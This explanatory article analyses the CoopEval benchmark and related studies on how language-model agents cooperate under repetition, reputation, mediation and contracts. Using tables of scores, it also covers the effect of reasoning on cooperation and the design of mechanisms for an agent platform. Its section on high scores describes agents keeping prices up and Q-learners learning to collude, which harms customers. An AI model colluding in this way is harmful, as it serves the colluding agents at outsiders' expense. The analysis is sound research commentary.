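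Tewolde and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with different values of δ and different numbers of visible rounds. The table below gives the rescaled results, with the main setting in the third row.

| Visible rounds | δ | Repetition | Reputation− | Reputation+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
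| 4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Repetition scored higher than both versions of reputation in every row, and its lowest score was in the main setting. Its score hardly depended on either parameter. The order of the two reputation versions was less stable, with Reputation+ scoring higher in the variant with two visible rounds and in the one with δ at 0.9. The claim that more information hurts therefore holds in the main setting but not in every variant.

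Both versions of reputation did best with either a shorter history or a lower δ. The benefit of a shorter history fits the idea that long records overwhelm the models, and it fits the experiments in which cooperation between fixed partners often fell as the visible history grew. For Reputation+, each extra round roughly doubles the number of lines in a two-player game, from six for two rounds to 14 for three and 30 for four. But the Reputation+ score fell from 0.54 to 0.36 and then rose to 0.41, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern.

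The score of Reputation− rose from 0.32 at δ = 0.9 to 0.54 at δ = 0.7, which is harder to understand. A lower δ makes another round less likely, so an agent has less to gain from a good reputation and should cooperate less.

The scoring may produce part of this effect. Each round counts δ times as much as the one before, so the first round makes up about 30% of the total when δ is 0.7 and about 10% when δ is 0.9. If agents cooperate more before anyone has a record than afterwards, a lower δ raises the score without any change in behaviour. For example, agents that cooperate 90% of the time in the first round and 30% afterwards would score 0.48 at δ = 0.7, 0.42 at 0.8 and 0.36 at 0.9. Round-by-round cooperation rates for each value of δ would show whether the models really became more cooperative when the future mattered less.

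Individual models' scores varied far more than the averages. Under Reputation+, Gemini without reasoning scored 0.89 with two visible rounds, 0.09 with three and 0.80 with four. No theory of reputation predicts this swing, which may reflect the partners and early defections the model happened to encounter. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.59 to 0.08 when δ dropped from 0.8 to 0.7, a change in the direction theory predicts.

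### How contracts divide the gains

Under contracting, both Gemini settings scored higher on average than full cooperation yields, while Claude and GPT-4o scored far lower. The table gives each model's score.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.138 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.055 |
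| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.72 | 1.55 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.778 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | −0.31 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.450 |

Heavy penalties can make a small lapse trigger a large transfer of points. In one of CoopEval's sample prompts, a contract gives a player 5 points from the other player for one action and makes it give the other player 8 for the alternative. Suppose both agents in a prisoner's dilemma sign this contract, with cooperation as the rewarded action. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each gets 2 points. If only one defects, it ends with 3 − 8 − 5 = −10 points and its partner with 0 + 5 + 8 = 13.

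An agent that signs this contract and then defects with only 10% probability gets 0.8 points on average against a partner that always cooperates, while the partner gets 3.1. GPT-4o's tendency to randomise would therefore lose it many points under such a contract. A contract can produce a high average payoff even as a careless signatory loses its share of the gains to more careful ones. Repetition doesn't allow comparable transfers, because an agent can lose no more in a round than the original payoffs allow.

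Claude's result in the public goods game is the most extreme, because it earned less than if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The result may come largely from one of the three runs, because the reported uncertainty is ±0.62 points for Claude but only ±0.003 for the population as a whole. Large payments from Claude to other models in a single run would produce this difference in uncertainty, because they would change Claude's payoff but not the average.

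Under mediation, a different model did worst. GPT-4o averaged 0.243, while Claude and both Gemini settings scored between 0.85 and 0.87. A mediator can't impose payments, so GPT-4o scored low mainly because it didn't delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that cooperates without delegating gets 0 points if its partner delegates, because a sensibly designed mediator defects on the partner's behalf.

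### After users switch to the better agents

The scores so far are for a population in which all six models stay equally common. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection, in which models that earn more take up a growing share of the population. The table compares the welfare recovered before and after selection.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
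| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was. Recovered welfare fell to exactly 0 in three of the four dilemmas, and the remaining 0.021 came entirely from the trust game. With a mechanism, models that defected too often lost their share instead.

Repetition gained the most in the games where it had been weak. Its score rose from 0.33 to 0.99 in the public goods game and from 0.36 to 1.00 in the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, only Gemini with reasoning matched the final population's average of 5 points in all three runs. Tewolde and colleagues consider the result for repetition especially impressive because repetition needs no trusted mediator or enforceable payments.

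Models that did well in a mixed population didn't always keep doing well as the population changed. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen's payoff fell from second-highest to second-lowest as the models it had profited from disappeared. Claude's average score under contracting, by contrast, rose from 0.557 to 0.798 once the occasional defectors had become rare.

Selection doesn't improve the weaker models. Against the final populations, GPT-4o still scored only 0.251 under mediation, almost the same as before. If a platform's users do leave agents that earn less, the choice among repetition, mediation and contracting would make almost no difference to welfare in these games.

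Reputation has no score after selection because partners change every round, and it might not have improved in the same way. In the public goods game under Reputation−, the two Gemini settings free-rode least in the first round and had the lowest scores, 0.01 and 0.02, while Qwen free-rode often in that round and had the highest, 0.44. Under repetition, Gemini without reasoning earned more in this game than any other model. If users copied the highest earners under reputation, they might spread free-riding, though nobody has tested this yet.

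## From a ranking to a choice of mechanism

Contracting recovered the most welfare in CoopEval, so a platform owner might conclude that contracts are the mechanism to use. An owner who can't enforce payments might go further down the list and pick repetition over reputation. Either choice relies on five premises:

- The differences between the scores are real.
- The tested version of each mechanism is typical of its kind.
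- The tested agents resemble those the platform will host.
- A higher score is a better result.
- The platform can provide the mechanism.

### Comparing the mechanisms game by game

Tewolde and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±0.141 for repetition's average score and ±0.138 for that of Reputation−. The ±0.141 is the standard error of repetition's four game scores, so it mostly reflects that some games are harder than others. The public goods game, for example, is hard under both mechanisms. The slight overlap between the two ranges is therefore not a good reason to think that repetition's lead is an accident. The table removes the variation in difficulty by subtracting one mechanism's score from the other's within each game, using the unrounded payoffs.

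| Difference in welfare recovered | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition minus Reputation− | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Mediation minus repetition | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Contracting minus repetition | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.35 | −0.11 | 0.21 |

Repetition beat Reputation− in all four games, and each of the six models earned more on average under repetition than under Reputation−. If the games were a random sample of the dilemmas agents might face, the 95% confidence interval for repetition's lead would be about 0.12 to 0.41. The intervals for leads over repetition would be −0.24 to 0.68 for contracting and −0.15 to 0.37 for mediation. Both include zero, so four games are too few to establish that either mechanism generally beats repetition.

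Tewolde and colleagues chose the games to cover different kinds of problem, so these intervals are only a rough guide. The evidence is firmer within a single game. Repetition's advantage over contracting in the trust game is almost six times its standard error across the three runs, so it is unlikely to be noise for these models. But contracting's small lead in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the settings. Repetition scored between 0.84 and 0.86 in all four variants with a different history length or continuation probability, at least as high as contracting's 0.84.

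An owner who knows which games the platform's agents will play can therefore do better than follow the average ranking. If the other three games are equally common, repetition overtakes mediation once trust problems make up a little over two thirds of all interactions, and contracting once they make up about three quarters.

### One version of each mechanism

Reputation− recovered 0.41 of the welfare in the prisoner's dilemma, and public gossip recovered 0.86 on average in the donation game of Zhu and colleagues. The two figures are not comparable because the experiments differ in many ways. If they were, a reputation system would beat repetition and match contracting.

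| | Reputation− in CoopEval | Gossip in ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| What agents see of a partner | Its moves in the last three rounds | All messages posted about it |
| Benefit of helping, for a cost of 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Weight of the next round | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Population | Six different models | Apparently copies of one model |
| Help with equilibrium reasoning | None | Included in the main runs |
| How a model chooses | It states probabilities and a program draws the action | It picks the action |
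| Randomness setting (temperature) | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all of these differences make cooperation easier in ALIGN. Helping brings a larger benefit there, the future counts for more, and copies of one model probably interpret a message the same way. When Zhu and colleagues removed just the help with equilibrium reasoning, the average fell only to 0.83. Nobody has isolated the effects of the other differences.

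Still, repetition reached 0.77 with the same models, payoffs and continuation probability, so difficult conditions alone can't explain the 0.41. The problem must lie in the changing partners, the records, or how the models used the records.

One candidate is the lack of a shared norm, which Tewolde points to. ALIGN's experiment with simple signals seems to support this. In that experiment, stating what the signals 0 and 1 meant raised average cooperation from 0.43 to 0.77.

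However, that convention solved a different problem. Without an agreed meaning, an ALIGN agent couldn't tell whether a 1 was praise or a warning. A CoopEval agent can see exactly what its partner did but lacks a rule for deciding whether the partner was justified, for instance in defecting on a known cheat. ALIGN's gossip also reached 0.86 without any written rule for good conduct. Perhaps it was enough that the recipient, who had seen the act, added a judgement to the record.

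A more direct test would change CoopEval only by labelling each agent "good" or "bad" under a rule such as simple standing, with all agents starting as good. If reputation's score in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 0.41 to 0.77, repetition would no longer lead in that game. If the score barely moved, the lack of such a rule would not be the main cause. Tewolde and colleagues leave reputation mechanisms with built-in norms to future work, so this explanation remains plausible but untested.

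Different versions of contracts also perform very differently. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, had language-model agents fish from a shared pond and negotiate rules by majority vote. When the fish regrew at a predictable rate, agreements that nobody enforced raised the total gain by about 32 units compared with discussion alone, while contracts enforced by a program lowered it by about 28. In CoopEval, enforced contracts scored highest. The games differ, but an owner can't assume that any enforced contract will do as well as those in CoopEval, where a contract needed every agent's signature and the payoffs were simple and fully known.

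### Whether reasoning makes agents less cooperative

The six players in CoopEval all use models from 2025 or earlier. A platform will host newer models, which may reason longer before they act. Two studies from 2025 suggest that longer reasoning lowers cooperation.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that answer directly with reasoning models from the same companies. Each model played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and a four-player public goods game, 100 times each. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

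| Models, direct and reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, direct | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, direct | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

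The drop was large for OpenAI's and Google's models but small for Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated to begin with. Because GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps.

Groups of four agents then played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups ended with 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups with 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall, and the drop in cooperation ultimately lowered individual earnings too.

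*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven agents a way to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. It then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool, which grew by 60%. Punishing took one token from the punisher and three from the target. Agents would average 52 tokens a round if all contributed fully and 40 if none contributed. Welfare recovered is therefore the average payoff minus 40, divided by 12.

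| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff | Welfare recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.57 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.31 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.12 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | −0.25 |

The reasoning model o1-mini contributed little, but more reasoning did not always mean more free-riding. Across o3-mini's three reasoning settings, contributions rose with more reasoning while payoffs fell. At the high setting, the agents' contributions alone would have given them about 47.5 tokens a round. They ended with 37, so punishment apparently destroyed more than the contributions had created. Results at this setting varied widely between runs.

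Neither study gave the agents a clear reason to expect that cooperation would benefit them. Li and Shirado told them only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' labels every round, so no agent could recognise a former partner or look up a particular agent's record. Their prompts also didn't state a goal. The two studies are therefore better evidence of how readily models cooperate on their own than of how they respond to repetition or reputation.

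Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives. DeepSeek-V3.1 never cooperated without gossip, whether its reasoning mode was on or off. With gossip, it cooperated 100% of the time with reasoning and 94% without. CoopEval makes a similar comparison for Gemini 3 Flash. Under repetition, the model scored 0.627 with reasoning and 0.650 without. Under mediation, it scored 0.868 with reasoning and 0.853 without.

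These results are compatible. Reasoning tends to remove cooperation that isn't in an agent's interest, and it can preserve cooperation that a mechanism makes worthwhile, but it doesn't always. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on long histories, step-by-step reasoning often reduced cooperation even though agents knew that another round was almost certain. Reasoning therefore makes mechanisms more necessary but doesn't guarantee that they work.

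Newer models also seem to need a mechanism. Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight five models put on the group's total payoff, based on their choices in one-shot games without contracts or instructions about whose payoff to pursue. The weight was about 4 for GPT-4o but between 0 and 0.11, close to pure self-interest, for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. So CoopEval's finding that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas extends beyond the models it tested. Its ranking of mechanisms may not hold for newer models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from later in 2026.

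The ranking depends on how common each of the six models is. When selection changed their shares, contracting's lead over repetition fell from 0.214 to 0.007. An owner who expects users to switch models quickly therefore has little reason to use contracts if repetition is available.

It is unclear how quickly that would happen, because a step in the simulation could stand for a day or a year. An agent that always earns half a point more than another takes about 46 steps to go from equally common to ten times as common. In the meantime, the platform's users would get the lower payoffs.

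### When a high score is bad news

Players' gains can harm outsiders, as when the sellers in the traveler's dilemma keep their prices up. An owner who wants low prices would prefer a score of 0 in this game to a score of 1. The next table shows the averages recalculated with the traveler's dilemma scores reversed, so that 0.71 counts as 0.29.

| Mechanism | Published average | High prices count as harm |
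|---|---|---|
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.697 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.611 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.657 |
| Reputation− | 0.321 | 0.551 |
| Reputation+ | 0.227 | 0.465 |
| None | 0.072 | 0.290 |

Repetition moves above mediation in the ranking and nearly matches contracting. Reputation− also comes much closer to the top mechanisms, because it did not help sellers keep their prices up.

Sellers can collude without making an agreement. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies Q-learning, a standard method for learning from experience how much each action is worth. It proves that, under certain conditions, two Q-learners that start by always defecting can learn the strategy win-stay, lose-shift, which keeps them cooperating. Economists who observed similar behaviour in simulated markets treat it as collusion. The proof assumes self-play,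 but the paper cites simulations in which learners cooperated most of the time without it.

Arguably, any tool for cooperation can serve a cartel, and the owner can decide where to use it. Repeatedly pairing a supplier with its client helps both, while repeated pricing between the same two competitors may hurt their customers. Contracts still have an advantage, because a platform can read a contract and refuse one that fixes prices, whereas collusion through repetition leaves no such document. Tewolde and colleagues advise caution in applying their results, because cooperation among some agents can reduce total welfare.

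### What a contract can't see

A mechanism with a high score can also lose welfare in ways that the benchmark's games leave out. In CoopEval, a contract covers everything a player can do. Suppose instead that the data-cleaning and translating agents can each do either a careful job or a quick one. A careful job takes 1 more point from the worker and gives the client 2 more. Because nobody can verify care, a contract can reward only delivery. Each self-interested agent then delivers a quick job, and the pair loses 2 points of welfare that the contract can't recover.

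Huang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. A mechanism has to apply the same rule to all situations it can't tell apart, even if the best action differs between them. For a given mechanism, let W* be the highest possible welfare in a situation and W_eq the highest that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium. The expected loss is

average over all situations of (W* − W_eq)

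The theorem assumes that, under every mechanism the designer could use, there is a positive probability that no welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium. When that happens, W_eq is below W*, and otherwise it is never above W*, so the expected loss is positive. If it happens 10% of the time and the next-best outcome is 2 points worse, agents lose at least 0.2 points on average.

The proof depends mainly on this assumption. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when contracts can cover everything or when payments for the right outcome have no limit, though they consider such settings unrealistic. CoopEval's games are such settings, so its near-perfect scores after selection don't contradict the theorem. But agents may not reach those scores on a platform where part of the work stays hidden.

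Agents that care about others could do better. Suppose an agent maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the group's total payoff. Careful work lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1, so the agent works carefully whenever λ is above 1.

To test this, Huang and colleagues added a hidden choice of high or low effort to the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often five models reached the best joint outcome under different instructions.

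| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| None | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

With enforced contracts, the self-interested agents cooperated in 82% of cases but often with low effort. Contracts worked well when they covered everything that mattered. Without the hidden choice, the self-interested agents came within 16 percentage points of the prosocial agents, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

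Huang and colleagues conclude that developers must build prosocial agents, since mechanisms alone are not enough. The bottom row supports this less than it appears to, because it mostly shows that models told to maximise the total can do so. The middle row suggests a more modest remedy, which is to let agents make agreements. Agents with no instruction about whose payoff to pursue reached the best outcome almost 90% of the time once they had made an agreement, whether or not anybody enforced it.

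Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. In the fishing simulations, a single selfish agent could cause a collapse and gain more than the others along the way. This is one reason to pair prosocial agents with a mechanism. If a prosocial agent does a careful job for a partner that sends nothing, it loses 2 points. With a contract that secures at least a quick job in return, it breaks even.

This kind of prosociality also doesn't protect outsiders. An agent that maximises the group's total payoff in the traveler's dilemma would keep its price at 5, because the group doesn't include the customers. A developer who wants prosocial agents must decide whose welfare the agents should count.

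### What each mechanism needs

The best mechanism on paper is no use to an owner who can't provide it.

| Mechanism | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Partners that meet again, can observe each other's conduct and don't know when the last round is | Partners rarely meet again, or both know the end |
| Reputation | Names that agents can't cheaply replace, reliable records and a common way to judge them | Cheats return under new names or buy praise |
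| Mediation | A trusted third party that can act for the agents | Agents don't delegate, or the third party can't do the work itself |
| Contracting | Conduct that an outsider can verify and payments that somebody enforces | Important conduct stays hidden, or an agent can't pay |

Three cases show how these requirements can change the choice.

Suppose the data-cleaning agent works for the same client every week, with a 0.95 probability each week that the arrangement continues. The two already meet repeatedly, so the platform has to do almost nothing to set up repetition. Repetition also did better than contracting in CoopEval's trust game, which resembles a client paying before the work is delivered.

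The main danger is slow detection. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, a supplier that cheats gains 1 point a week until the client notices, and then loses 1 point a week for good. If the client takes *L* weeks to notice, honest work pays as long as

δ^*L* ≥ 1/2

The client can take up to 13 weeks at a continuation probability of 0.95, but only three at 0.8. A platform can therefore strengthen repetition by checking a sample of the work early. If the arrangement has a fixed end date, the last deliveries need another safeguard, such as a deposit.

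In a market where thousands of agents each trade once with a stranger, repetition isn't available, so its lead over reputation is irrelevant. The owner should compare reputation with the other available mechanisms and with no mechanism. In the trust game, Reputation− recovered 0.67 of the welfare, compared with 0.09 without a mechanism.

Contracting scored 0.78 in the same game, but it needs someone to verify the work. Suppose cheating gains an agent 1 point and the platform detects it 40% of the time. To deter cheating, the deposit that a detected cheat forfeits must be at least 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 points. If a detected cheat would also lose 1.5 points of business from a bad record, a deposit of 1 point is enough, because 0.4 × (1 + 1.5) = 1. Reputation can therefore make contracts affordable for agents with little money, but only if a cheat can't escape a bad record by returning under a new name.

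**A shared resource.** Agents that draw on a common resource, such as a fishing pond or a pool of computing time, face a problem like the public goods game, where contracting scored 0.88 and repetition 0.33. If the owner can limit what each agent takes, no dilemma remains and the agents need no cooperation mechanism. Otherwise, these scores seem to favor contracts, but enforced contracts did badly in the fishing simulations for two reasons.

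First, the agents set their catch limits too low. Among self-interested agents in a pond with predictable regrowth, enforced contracts made the fish last 8.3 months instead of 6.2, but the efficiency score fell from 0.84 to 0.65. Second, the agents rarely revised a bad contract, renegotiating in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the current one was inefficient. An owner could address both problems by suggesting a limit and setting review dates.

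Unpredictable regrowth makes a fixed limit harder to get right. Suppose five agents share a pond of 100 fish. If the remaining fish double in number after each month's catch, the agents can take 10 each and the pond recovers fully. If their number grows by only half, the agents can take no more than 6.7 each. A limit of 10 shrinks the stock to 75 in a bad month, while a limit of 6.7 wastes a third of the possible catch in a good one. A limit tied to the latest count of fish would at least adjust after a mistake.

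Self-interested agents also tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds under enforced contracts and 39% under unenforced ones. Averaged over all contract settings, replacing a group without prosocial agents with a fully prosocial one raised the total gain by about 120 units, almost four times the effect of an unenforced agreement. An owner who also supplies the agents, such as a company whose own agents share its computers, can choose prosocial ones, but an open platform can't count on having them.

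### Mechanism cards

Tewolde proposes that designers publish a mechanism card for each mechanism, similar to the model cards that AI companies release with their models. The card would state what infrastructure the mechanism requires, what its formal model guarantees, which implementation was tested, how well it performed and what safety failures occurred.

The entry on failures matters even for a mechanism that raises cooperation. Kundu and colleagues found that agents generally cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them. According to Tewolde, however, it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful evaluation or from random controls. If agents trust a score without good grounds, a cheat could fake it.

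A card would also need a date and a list of the models tested, because results for one generation of models may not hold for the next. Tewolde doubts that any mechanism will be best everywhere, since designers in different settings control different parts of the interaction.
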